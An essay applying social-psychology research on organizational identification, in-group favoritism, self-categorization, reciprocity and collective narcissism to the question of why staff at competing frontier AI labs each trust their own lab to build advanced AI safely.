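# Organizational identification and favoritism toward one's own AI lab

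## What organizational identification is and which belief it may explain

Safety researchers at several competing AI companies each believe that their own company should be among those building the most advanced AI. One possible explanation is organizational identification, a term from social psychology for the degree to which people define themselves as members of an organization and feel its successes and failures as their own. People who identify strongly with an employer tend to think better of it than of its rivals. It is hard to tell how much this explains the researchers' belief, partly because some of them may be right about their company.

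The companies in question are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sam Altman's OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Dario Amodei's Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The people in charge don't claim that the work is safe. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, collects public statements that three of them made on one day in November 2026. Amodei suggested giving the government the power to block training runs, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a call for a global pact on human control. All three labs still build AI, usually arguing that a less careful company would otherwise take their place.

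The belief is well attested at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who worked on model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said his colleagues believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, so they had the best chance of building superhuman AI safely. Nolan (2026) reported this in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, along with a response from Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

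The evidence is thinner for the other labs. An unnamed commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, worries that people in many different AI companies all trust their own company to use power better than whichever one would replace it. In the same discussion, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao guesses that most OpenAI staff don't take extinction from AI seriously, and that people there justify their work by arguing that someone else would do it anyway. That belief is weaker than trusting one's own company more, because a person can think it useless to abstain without thinking OpenAI is any better than the alternative.

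"My lab should be among the builders" can be true of several labs at once, but "my lab is the most responsible one" can be true of only one. If the staffs of four labs all believe the second claim, at least three of them are wrong, and something other than accurate observation must explain their belief, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which staffs are wrong.

### Identification, commitment and money

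Management scholars had written about identification since at least the 1940s. Ashforth and Mael (1989), in *Social identity theory and the organization*, applied social identity theory to that research. The theory holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and the paper described identification as a perception of oneness with a group. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, defined the core of identification with three statements a member could make: I belong to this organization, belonging is important to me, and I have feelings about it. Outside that core are the organization's values, goals and beliefs, which members usually but not always adopt. So a researcher can feel wholly part of a lab and still reject its argument for why it should exist. The paper treats behavior as a likely result of identification rather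 than part of the definition.

They also separated a passing sense of membership from a deeper kind, in which the organization becomes part of how someone sees himself generally. An experimenter can induce the passing kind in an afternoon, and it fades when the session ends. Years at an AI company, among friends who work there too, seem more likely to produce the deeper kind. But a researcher may identify most with something other than the lab. In *Back to the Future* (2024), a look back after 35 years, Ashforth and Mael wrote that they would now pay less attention to the organization and more to other targets of identification, because those often matter more. For a safety researcher, that target might be a small team or the field of AI safety as a whole.

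People most easily confuse identification with organizational commitment. A committed employee thinks well of his employer but sees himself as separate from it, and he could feel the same about another firm that earned it. Identification also differs from job satisfaction, which means liking the job. An engineer may love her work at Google DeepMind but feel little when a newspaper attacks the company, while a colleague who identifies with the company may be miserable for a week over the same article. Ashforth and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Herrbach that linked identification, unlike commitment, to negative emotions. Identification and commitment often correlate strongly in questionnaires, and some commitment items read just like identification items, but researchers can distinguish the two measures statistically.

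Financial interest is also distinct from identification. Many lab employees hold equity, which gives them a reason to want the company to prosper whether or not they feel any bond with it. An employee's opinions can also conflict with their financial interest. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, says Daniel Kokotajlo declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which put at risk about $2 million in vested equity, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

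The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he acknowledged that equity could distort his judgment. An Anthropic employee replied in the LessWrong comments that equity made up a tiny fraction of their own bias, and that their social environment, a stable high-status job and the appeal of having inside knowledge all influenced them more. Another reader objected that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it isn't there. That objection seems right, and it applies to the social pressures too.

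### Favoritism and derogation

Suppose two bakeries sell loaves that people can't tell apart in a blind tasting. A woman who works at one of them rates its loaf nine out of ten and the other bakery's seven, so she prefers her own but still thinks the other is decent. This is in-group favoritism, which means judging or treating one's own group better than another when the facts don't justify it. If her bakery's bread really were better, the same scores would be fair. Out-group derogation goes beyond preferring one's own group and means actively judging another group as worse. She would be doing this if she told customers, with no reason to think so, that the other bakery uses stale flour.

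The last possibility makes the labs a difficult case. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi caricatured an attitude he had met in some Anthropic staff, who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than "those other idiots" do. Zvi dislikes the tone, which sounds like derogation, but he shares part of the opinion. He is an outsider, and he also judges that OpenAI's cultural problems run deeper than Anthropic's.

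Ashforth and colleagues report that the founders of social identity theory expected group membership to lead to bias against a rival only where members identify strongly with their group, the groups compare themselves and compete, and the rival matters to the group's own standing. Frontier labs plainly compete and compare themselves with one another, but how strongly their staff identify with them is unknown.

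### Three ways to arrive at a high opinion

Identification could shape the judgment itself. A researcher might join with an ordinary view of the lab, come to see it as part of who she is, and then interpret ambiguous evidence in its favor.

Selection can fill an organization with people who favor it without changing anyone's mind, because those who already think well of it are the ones who join and stay. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives a toy example. A company faces a gamble with a 10 percent chance of destroying the world, and people's estimates of that chance vary randomly. If the company hires only people whose estimates are low enough for them to accept the risk, its whole staff will sincerely but mistakenly favor the gamble. According to leogao, many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave, largely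 because of stress.

If doubters leave a lab, approval of its strategy rises among those who stay, and a rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. The venture firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic retained 80 percent of people hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent and OpenAI 67 percent (Fortune, 2025). Suppose a lab keeps 67 of 100 hires, and 60 of the 100 approved of its strategy on arrival. If all 33 who left were doubters, approval would rise to 60 out of 67, or about 90 percent, without anyone changing their mind. The true effect must be smaller, because people also leave for money or out of boredom. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Sorting by belief would produce that ratio, but so would better pay or an accurate view of which lab is the better place.

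Employees also see which safety tests delayed a product and whether managers listen when someone objects, while outsiders mostly see what the company publishes. An employee's opinion of the company, whether high or low, could rest on this inside knowledge.

Each explanation, taken alone, leads to a different pattern of evidence:

| Explanation | Opinion before joining | Opinion after joining | Opinion after a move to a rival | Outsiders who see the same evidence |
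|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Ordinary | Rises as attachment grows | Drops, while opinion of the new lab rises | Still think less of the lab |
| Selection | Already high | Stays level, while doubters leave | Was often low before the move | Still disagree, as they did before |
| Inside knowledge | Ordinary | Goes up or down with what people learn | Survives the move | Come to agree |

A correlation between identifying with a lab and thinking well of it would not show why the two go together. Weisman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Antecedents of Organizational Identification*, reviewed 394 articles on what produces identification, and a good opinion of the employer repeatedly appears as a possible cause. Employees identify more with organizations that they consider prestigious, honest and socially responsible. In one study, workers in India who viewed their company's reputation more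 favorably identified with it more strongly a month later. If good opinions cause identification, a researcher might identify with Anthropic because she has concluded that it is careful.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same person. Carlsmith preferred Anthropic to some of its competitors before he started, which is selection. He thought the company was net positive in expectation, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He recognized that a lab can be an echo chamber, but he declined to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his new colleagues' views. If he agrees with them more in three years, either identification or learning could explain it. His opinion of the *other* labs is a better test. A new Anthropic employee gains a lot of private information about Anthropic and much less about Google DeepMind, so inside knowledge would be a poor explanation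 if his opinion of DeepMind fell after he joined.

Public candor from insiders is weaker evidence against favoritism than it looks. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 percent and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Nolan, Marks added that the more senior employees are more worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. These statements are frank about the technology, but someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous has, if anything, more reason to want it in the hands of the lab he trusts most, so alarm about AI is compatible with favoritism toward one's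 own lab. It would be stronger evidence if insiders ranked their own lab below a rival or wanted it to stop, and Ya Libnan does mention staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who want to end the training of new models.

### Why the cause of a belief doesn't settle its truth

Proof that identification produced a researcher's faith in OpenAI would not show whether OpenAI deserves it. Similarly, a mother may think her daughter is the best violinist in the school because she is the girl's mother, and the daughter may still be the best. Finding out requires listening to the children play, because studying the mother's affection can't settle the question.

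The cause of the belief does change how much it should count as evidence for other people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insider would praise the lab's safety work 90 percent of the time if the work were good and 80 percent of the time if it were bad. A listener who starts out 50 percent confident that the work is good should move only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent, after hearing the praise, because the insider would probably have given it either way. An inspector who praises good work 70 percent of the time and bad work 20 percent of the time would move the same listener to about 78 percent. If the insider instead criticizes the work, which happens 10 percent of the time when it is good and 20 percent when it is bad, the listener should drop to about 33 percent. On these assumptions, an insider's criticism is much stronger evidence than an insider's praise.

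Selection is a reason to discount praise, just as identification is, since either one makes praise likely even when the work is bad. Inside knowledge is a reason to discount it less, because a well-informed insider's verdict depends more on what the work is actually like. The right discount therefore depends on the mix of selection, identification and knowledge, which outsiders can't determine from a single testimonial. The Anthropic employee who defended holding equity made this point in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. The employee felt justified in trusting his or her own judgment but did not think that readers should trust it on the information they had.

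One commenter there suggested that a call for caution is more credible when it would cost the speaker money. They thought this works mainly inside a company, because outsiders struggle to tell what is in the company's interest, and many see warnings of extinction as advertising. Another pointed out that AI pessimists also spend their time with people who agree with them. If lab staff's views deserve less weight for that reason, so do the pessimists', to some degree.

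### What researchers have measured at the labs

A brief search found no published study that measured organizational identification among frontier lab staff. The closest was *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot survey of the AI community whose participants included 67 people from Google DeepMind, 42 from the rest of Google and 30 from Apple. DeepMind had a slightly smaller share of unfavorable answers than the other employers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Favorable answers about a workplace are also closer to job satisfaction than to identification.

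AIWI and Coventry University have also developed an anonymous survey, which is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover worries about AI risk, barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not compare or rank the companies. Nobody can yet say how strongly the staff of any frontier lab identify with it, or whether Anthropic's do so more than OpenAI's.

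## Theories of why members favor their own group

Knowing how strongly Anthropic's staff identify with the company would not explain why that attachment should improve their opinion of it. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions about when favoritism should appear and what should make it go away.

### Social identity theory

In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif attributed hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest, in which both groups want something only one can have. Henri Tajfel then found favoritism even without such a conflict. He sorted people into groups on trivial grounds and asked them to divide money between anonymous members of both groups. They tended to give more to their own group, though they couldn't keep any of the money themselves, and they would accept less for their group if that put it further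 ahead of the other.

*An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) argues that people favor their own group because they want to think well of themselves. Their groups are part of their self-image, so they want those groups to be good. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so they look for comparisons in which their own group does better. If their group keeps doing worse, they may try to overtake the other group, change the terms of the comparison, or leave.

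People compare their group with only some other groups. A hospital's surgeons measure themselves against the hospital across town, not the fire brigade. Tajfel and Turner expected the pressure to stand out to be greatest against groups that are similar and close by. Turner tested this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed a topic in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another's. He told them the exercise measured verbal intelligence, which the arts students considered important and the science students did not. The arts students were more biased toward their own group than the science students were. On some measures, bias also rose against a similar opponent. But when Turner hadn't told the students which faculty was better, they were no more biased against similar opponents than dissimilar ones, and sometimes less. The experiment therefore only partly supports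 the prediction about similar groups.

A group that loses on one measure can look for another on which it compares better. Tajfel and Turner cite a study in which children competed at building huts, and the experimenter gave one group worse materials. Those children started building things around the hut, where they could still do well. Other people are hard to persuade that the surroundings count, and Tajfel and Turner expected tension to rise if the new measure threatened the other group's lead.

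Leading groups also feel this pressure. The football teams that finish first and second in a league keep comparing themselves with each other because their order could reverse next season. A leading group can also feel threatened when its values conflict with the basis of its superiority. Tajfel and Turner expected such a group to look for new ways to distinguish itself. An AI company that owes its influence to building a technology it considers dangerous faces a similar conflict.

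Part of Tajfel and Turner's theory suggests that favoritism at the labs might be mild. They expected people who believe they can easily move to a better group to act more as individuals and to differ more from one another in how they treat outsiders. Engineers often move between AI companies. If staff at a company with high turnover were as uniform in their opinion of rivals as staff at a company with low turnover, that would be evidence against this part of the theory.

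Tajfel and Turner also admitted that in real life it is nearly impossible to separate a wish to be the better group from self-interest. In their example, workers who want to stay ahead of another group's pay may care about the gap itself, but the gap probably brings practical advantages too. The same difficulty applies to a lab that wants to lead on safety, since a reputation for safety can also bring in customers and recruits.

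### Does self-esteem drive it?

If people favor their group in order to feel good about themselves, then favoring it should raise their self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem should favor it more. Rubin and Hewstone (1998), in *Social identity theory's self-esteem hypothesis*, checked both claims against more than 40 studies. They found more support for the first than for the second, but no convincing evidence for the hypothesis as a whole. They thought this was partly because most researchers' questionnaires had asked people how much they valued themselves in general, whereas the theory concerns how people feel at a given moment as members of a particular group.

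An experiment by Lemyre and Smith shows why it is hard to test whether the chance to discriminate affects self-esteem. Being put into groups or given something meaningful to do might also affect it, so the researchers randomly assigned 135 undergraduates to eight conditions to separate these effects. The chance to discriminate did affect self-esteem, but the effect depended on whether the experimenters had put the students into groups.

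Aberson, Healy and Romero (2000), in *Ingroup Bias and Self-Esteem*, pooled the results of 34 studies and found the opposite of the second claim. People with high self-esteem showed more bias than people with low self-esteem when they had to say outright that their own group was better. When they could favor it indirectly, for example by rating a task that other members had done, the two were about equally biased. Aberson and colleagues concluded that people with low self-esteem are biased too, but that some situations keep them from showing it.

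The measures in these studies don't distinguish favoritism toward one's own group from derogation of the other. *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations* (Rivera, Vu and Backstrom, 2024) therefore pooled only studies that recorded people's opinions of each group separately, which left 37 studies and up to 15,764 participants. Self-esteem had a correlation of about 0.15 with liking one's own group and 0.06 with liking the other group, so people with higher self-esteem tended to think slightly better of both groups, especially their own. Self-esteem accounts for only about 2 percent of the differences in how much people like their own group. None of the 37 studies manipulated self-esteem, so they can't show whether it affects opinions of either group.

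This result counts against the self-esteem motive at the center of the theory. In *Towards a clearer understanding of social identity theory's self-esteem hypothesis*, Martiny and Rubin (2016) reformulated the hypothesis to make its predictions more specific. Such revisions are legitimate, but they need new tests because the old studies prompted them. The evidence for a link between identification and favoritism is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it. Aberson and colleagues found that measures of group identification predicted bias, while the standard scale of collective self-esteem did not.

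People may also identify with groups for reasons other than pride. Johnson, Morgeson and Hekman, in *Cognitive and Affective Identification*, distinguished defining oneself as a member of an organization from feeling happy and proud about it. Across three studies, neurotic people scored higher on the first and extraverts on the second. Johnson and colleagues think neurotic people wanted to reduce uncertainty about where they stood and how to behave. If they're right, a researcher who finds the future of AI frightening might identify with her lab because it tells her what to do about that future, even if belonging there doesn't make her proud.

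### Self-categorization theory

Social identity theory left open which of a person's many groups shapes their judgment at a given moment. John Turner and several colleagues published an answer, self-categorization theory, in 1987. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes three levels at which people can see themselves: as individuals, as members of a group that differs from other groups, and as human beings. When one level becomes more prominent, the others become less so.

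A group identity becomes active when it comes easily to mind and fits the situation. Turner and colleagues expressed part of this fit as the meta-contrast ratio, which is the average difference between the members of a possible group and everyone else, divided by the average difference among the members. The higher the ratio, the more the members look like a group.

Suppose two Anthropic researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 and 30 percent are in a room with two OpenAI researchers who put it at 10 and 15. The Anthropic pair differ from the OpenAI pair by 12.5 percentage points on average and from each other by 10, for a ratio of 1.25. Then two protesters walk in, and both say 90 percent. The ratio for the Anthropic pair against everyone else rises to 3.9, but the ratio for all four lab researchers against the protesters is 6.6. The researchers' estimates haven't changed,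 but on this measure alone, the four should now feel like one group.

Once an identity is active, people see themselves less as individuals and more as typical members of the group, which Turner and colleagues called depersonalization. People who identify strongly also adopt the group's usual opinions and assume that other members do too. The theory can therefore explain how a flattering view of a lab might spread there without anybody arguing for it. It also offers an explanation of group polarization, the tendency of opinions to move further in the direction a group already favors.

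The comparison group seems to matter. Hornsey cites a 1992 study in which Australians' stereotype of Americans changed depending on whether Iraq was included in the comparison. *Ingroup bias as a function of salience, relevance, and status* (Mullen, Brown and Smith, 1992) combined 137 tests of bias toward one's own group and found a moderate effect overall, and a stronger one when something drew attention to people's membership.

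Self-categorization theory is easy to misuse, however. If a researcher defends her lab, someone can say afterwards that her lab identity must have been active, and if she criticizes it, that some other identity was. Testing the theory fairly requires fixing the comparison group in advance and predicting which way her opinion will move. If her ratings of the labs stayed the same whichever group she compared herself with, the theory would explain little about them.

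### Favors that come back

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought Tajfel's participants might have had a more practical motive. People depend on help from others, and they expect to get it mostly from members of their own group. Helping one member earns them a reputation that makes other members willing to help them later. Yamagishi called this bounded generalized reciprocity. It is generalized because the repayment can come from anyone in the group, and bounded because people don't expect it from outsiders.

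Suppose debugging a colleague's code takes a researcher four hours and saves the colleague ten. If she sees a 60 percent chance that somebody at the company will one day save her ten hours in return, she can expect six hours back. If she does the same for a researcher at another company and sees only a 10 percent chance of similar help in return, she can expect one hour back. She would have reason to help only her colleague, even if she likes them equally and thinks their companies equally good.

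The two theories differ on when favoritism should weaken. If people favor their group because they want it to look good, they should do so even when nobody can repay them or find out. If they favor it because they want future help, they should do so less when they are anonymous or can't be repaid. They should also treat a stranger about as badly as a member of a rival group, because neither is likely to return a favor.

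In *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence and supported the reciprocity explanation. They cited meta-analyses in which people favored their own group more when they depended on one another than when one person divided money and the other could not respond. People also cooperated more with their own group when other members could see the choice, and they withheld cooperation from strangers about as often as from members of other groups. In one set of experiments, children and adults in the United States and Germany showed less bias toward their own newly formed group when they expected to work with the other group.

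De Dreu and colleagues also report that identification often fails to predict how much more people cooperate with their own group, and they argue that identification results from cooperation rather than causing it. This seems to conflict with the finding that identification predicts bias, but the difference may arise because De Dreu's evidence mostly concerns cooperation, which requires people to give something up, while many studies of bias ask only for an opinion. Reciprocity explains favors better than it explains opinions, since a researcher gains nothing by privately believing that her lab is the most responsible one. She may well gain by saying so to colleagues, though, and if she says it often enough she may come to believe it.

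### Attachment without hostility

In 1999 the social psychologist Marilynn Brewer challenged the assumption that people who love their own group must dislike others. She argued that much discrimination comes from doing more for one's own people rather than from wanting to hurt anyone else. An employer who gives jobs to his friends' children may have nothing against the applicants he turns down.

De Dreu and colleagues describe a game that separates loyalty to one's own group from hostility toward another. Each player belongs to a group of three and receives some money, which the player can put into either of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group equally, but the second also takes money from the other group, so the only reason to choose it is to harm that group. In more than 20 experiments across the United States, Europe and the Middle East, people contributed to both pools,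 but they gave less, and less consistently, to the harmful one.

Brewer argued that loyalty to a group can turn into hostility toward outsiders when members feel threatened or believe their group is morally superior. People who think their own values are the only right ones find it hard to tolerate anyone who lives by different ones. She also warned that a shared goal can worsen relations between groups that don't trust each other, because each then depends on the other to behave well.

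There is fairly good evidence that threat makes people more hostile to other groups. In several experiments that De Dreu and colleagues review, people who attacked another group first did so more from fear of being attacked than from spite. Scarcity had a similar effect. Players attacked other groups more fiercely, and won more often, when they risked losing any money they held back. Tajfel and Turner saw no reason to think that wanting to be different must lead to conflict, though people often read them as predicting hostility everywhere. They suspected that it would lead to conflict when another group got in the way, but said this still needed testing.

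Brewer's account would be wrong if members' hostility toward rivals rose steadily with their attachment to their own group, even when they felt neither threatened nor morally superior.

### Narcissism, in people and in organizations

Pride in an employer can be calm or touchy, and in 1997 the management scholar Andrew Brown used the idea of narcissism to describe the touchy kind. He argued that people in organizations protect a shared self-image much as individuals do, by denying problems, explaining them away, exaggerating their own merits, taking credit for success while blaming failure on others, and feeling entitled to special treatment. Dennis Duchon and Brian Drake extended this idea in 2009, arguing that an extremely narcissistic organization might set up a formal ethics program and hardly change its behavior, because its people can justify whatever they do. Both arguments are theoretical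 and don't establish how common the pattern is.

Calling a company narcissistic is partly a metaphor, since a company has no feelings to hurt or self-esteem to protect. The literal part of the claim is about what its members believe, how its leaders respond to criticism, and which habits the company rewards, all of which researchers can check. The comparison with a personality disorder can mislead, because a company may have a boastful press office and a modest staff.

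In 2015 Benjamin Galvin, Donald Lange and Blake Ashforth described a form of narcissism found in individuals. People who identify with an organization ordinarily feel that it is part of who they are, but those who identify narcissistically feel that they are central to what the organization is. A founder who takes objections to the company's plan as personal insults fits the description. A longtime employee who believes the organization would lose its character without her may fit it too, although her belief might be correct.

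Psychologists have also measured a related attitude, collective narcissism, in ordinary group members. Agnieszka Golec de Zavala and colleagues introduced a questionnaire for it in 2009, defining it as an emotional investment in an unrealistic belief in the group's greatness. People rate how far they agree, for instance, that their group deserves special treatment, that they get angry when others criticize it, and that the world would be much better if the group had a major say in it.

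Someone with secure pride is glad to belong and thinks the group is worthwhile, but doesn't need outsiders to confirm it. Secure pride and collective narcissism often go together, so researchers separate them statistically. Golec de Zavala and two colleagues reported in 2013 that, once they removed the overlap between collective narcissism and ordinary satisfaction with the group, collective narcissism was associated with more negative attitudes toward other groups and satisfaction with less negative ones. Because people often hold both attitudes at once, a result about one with the other subtracted may describe few of them. Measuring collective narcissism separately would be of little use if it predicted hostility no better than satisfaction with the group did.

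A moral mission might strengthen this attitude. Psychologists have described a communal form of collective narcissism, in which people consider their group exceptionally caring or moral. For people who joined a company to do good, criticism of its conduct also calls their own goodness into question. They can't easily show that they prevented a disaster, so they may rely on outsiders to confirm that their work matters. But a moral mission could also have the opposite effect, because a researcher who cares more about preventing a catastrophe than about getting credit for it should want critics to find the mistakes.

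Researchers would also need to change the questionnaire before using it at a frontier lab. An employee who thinks that careful developers should lead in AI may agree that the world would be better if her lab had a major say in it. Her employer justifies its existence with that argument, and she could believe it calmly and for good reasons. Researchers would learn more from her answer to the question about anger.

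### A lab founded on safety

If social identity theory is right, people at a lab founded on safety will prefer to compare labs on safety, especially when their own lab trails in sales or in the power of its models. They should also be hardest on the rival that most resembles them. Suppose informed outsiders, used as a baseline, rate one competitor as fairly careful and another as reckless. Staff who need their lab to stand out should mark the careful competitor down further from this baseline, because it threatens their claim to be special. If they marked both down equally, or marked down only the reckless one, this part of the theory would not fit them.

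Self-categorization theory implies that members' opinions depend on who they are with. The theory predicts that an Anthropic researcher will think and speak most like an Anthropic researcher at a meeting with OpenAI staff, and more like a member of the whole AI field when she faces protesters who want all the labs to stop. Inside knowledge can't explain such a change, since she knows the same things about her lab in both situations.

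According to the reciprocity account, favoritism depends on the audience because colleagues can repay loyalty. If so, staff will praise the lab more in front of coworkers than in an anonymous survey, and those who work closely with a rival's researchers will be fairer to that rival. If staff who had already decided to leave the industry praised the lab just as much in private, a wish for future favors could hardly be the reason. It would be more plausible that they believed what they said, either because they identified with the lab or because the lab deserved the praise.

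In Brewer's account, staff can love their lab without ill will toward its rivals. But a safety lab has several of the conditions she thought dangerous. Its staff may believe they hold better values than their competitors, and may fear what those competitors will build. The labs also share the goal of getting through the arrival of advanced AI, but cannot trust one another to do it carefully. Contempt for rivals should therefore grow when a rival appears to be pulling ahead and fade when the labs reach agreements that each can verify. This prediction is hard to test because a reckless competitor is more dangerous when it pulls ahead, so fear of it may be good judgment.

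Collective narcissism would show more in how people react when someone else rates their lab lower than in how highly they rate it themselves. Two researchers could both call their lab the most responsible in the industry. If an outside reviewer ranked it second, the researcher with secure pride would want to know why, while the one high in collective narcissism would suspect that the reviewer had been paid.

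## Experiments on favoritism and double standards

Tajfel's first experiment on group favoritism involved 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15, who already knew one another, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. They guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, and the experimenters told each boy privately whether he was in the group of overestimators or underestimators. Neeson, in *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*, describes a second experiment, in which 48 boys looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and joined the group that supposedly shared their taste. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the experimenters ignored the boys' answers and assigned them at random. No boy knew who else was in his group.

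Each boy then worked through a series of tables. Every column offered two payments, one for an anonymous member of his own group and one for an anonymous member of the other. He might have to choose, for example, between 12 points for his own side and 11 for the other, or 11 and 9. A table that continues in the same steps looks like this:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's member gets | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
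| Other group's member gets | 1 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total paid out | 8 | 14 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

A boy who wants the most points for his own group, or for both groups combined, should choose the right-hand column. A boy who cares about fairness should choose 13 each. Only a boy who wants his group to be ahead has a reason to move further left, where his group loses one point for every two the other group loses.

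*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), by Tajfel and three colleagues, reported that the total paid out had no significant effect on the boys' choices. Their own group's profit had some effect, but the clearest influence was the size of the gap between the groups' profits, even when widening it cost their own group money. The researchers discussed this in terms of a general social norm about how to treat outsiders.

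The experimenters assigned the groups at random, so nobody joined the Klee group out of admiration for it or had inside knowledge of its merits. This rules out two of the explanations that compete with identification at a real lab. In *Mere Membership*, Dunham (2018) values minimal groups because they separate the effects of belonging from everything people learn about real groups. The experiments show that membership can cause favoritism, but they don't show that the boys identified deeply with their groups, which seems unlikely.

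### What strengthens or weakens it

*Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviewed 84 of these experiments, published between 1970 and 2015. People favored their group more when they had chosen it or found the basis for it meaningful, and when its members' rewards rose and fell together. Reminders of loyalty or competition also increased favoritism, while reminders of equality reduced it. Several of the conditions that increased favoritism are present at frontier labs, since employees choose their company, many hold equity in it, and the companies compete.

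Some other results fit this comparison less well. In a 1988 experiment by Michael Diehl, people discriminated less when the other group was more similar to theirs, whereas Tajfel and Turner expected similar rivals to discriminate more. Several studies let members talk among themselves before dividing the money, and none found that this increased discrimination. In another study, when people had to justify their decisions, members of high-status groups discriminated less but members of low-status groups discriminated more.

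Pechar and Kranton scored each experiment 0, 0.5 or 1 according to whether a condition increased discrimination. Their averages show how much researchers agree, but not how large the effects are. They also included only published articles, and most of the participants were white, middle-class students in Western countries. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025) studied a wider range of countries in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, they found favoritism in every one, but its strength varied.

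### How large the effect is

In 2014 Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled experiments in which people could give up something to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with members of another. The average difference was 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.

If people in such a game give an outsider $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.50, an effect of 0.32 means they would give a member of their own group about $5.80. If the amounts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to a member would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without favoritism. The effect is modest enough that someone who watched a few people play would probably miss it.

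The effect fell to 0.19 when one person divided the money and the other could do nothing in return. It rose to 0.42 when each person's result depended on what both of them did. It was also stronger when both players knew which groups they belonged to than when only one did, and when they acted at the same time rather than in turn. These results fit Yamagishi's reciprocity theory, but the effect that remained when no repayment was possible suggests that hope of repayment isn't the whole explanation.

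Balliet and his colleagues also concluded that the gap came from favoring one's own group, not from derogating the other. If the same were true at AI labs, an employee would give her own company too much credit without necessarily being unfair to its rivals. But the finding may not apply to the belief that one's own lab is the most responsible, because that is an opinion about conduct and these experiments measured generosity.

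### Excusing one's own side

In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested whether people judge the same act differently depending on who does it. Participants had to assign an easy, enjoyable task and a difficult, tedious one between themselves and a stranger. They could use a random procedure or decide for themselves. According to Northeastern University (2007), where both researchers worked, about 88 percent skipped the random procedure and took the easy task. People judged this less harshly when they had done it themselves than when someone they didn't know had. They were as lenient toward another person as toward themselves when the experimenters had told them that the person shared some trivial characteristic with them.

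The experiment had only 76 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*. An even split would put 19 in each of the four conditions: judging oneself, a similar person, a dissimilar person or a stranger. Comparing two groups of that size would detect a true effect of 0.32 standard deviations only about one time in six, and the effect would have to be roughly 0.9 for an 80 percent chance of detection. Studies this small also tend to overstate the size of the effects they do find.

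In *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans and did not get the original result. They sorted people into overestimators and underestimators of dots, then excluded data from anyone who had volunteered for the hard task. The remaining participants thought members of the other group had behaved about as fairly as members of their own. The *Moral Hypocrisy* entry in the replication registry FORRT lists this as the only replication and marks it as failed.

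Only the participants who said they identified strongly with their group favored it. This is what one would expect if identification, rather than membership alone, makes people lenient. However, the researchers randomly assigned the groups but not the strength of identification, so this part of the result is a correlation. People who grow attached to the label "overestimator" within minutes may take sides in every setting.

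Robertson and her colleagues also ran the experiment with 606 Democrats and Republicans. Participants thought members of the other party had assigned the tasks less fairly, though the tasks had nothing to do with politics. This time the bias was derogation of the other party, and it didn't vary significantly with how strongly people supported their own. The researchers suggest that derogation becomes the main bias when groups compete for something only one can win and disagree about morality. Frontier labs compete for customers and staff, and some of their employees disapprove of how other labs behave, so political parties may be a better comparison for them than groups formed by a dot-estimation task.

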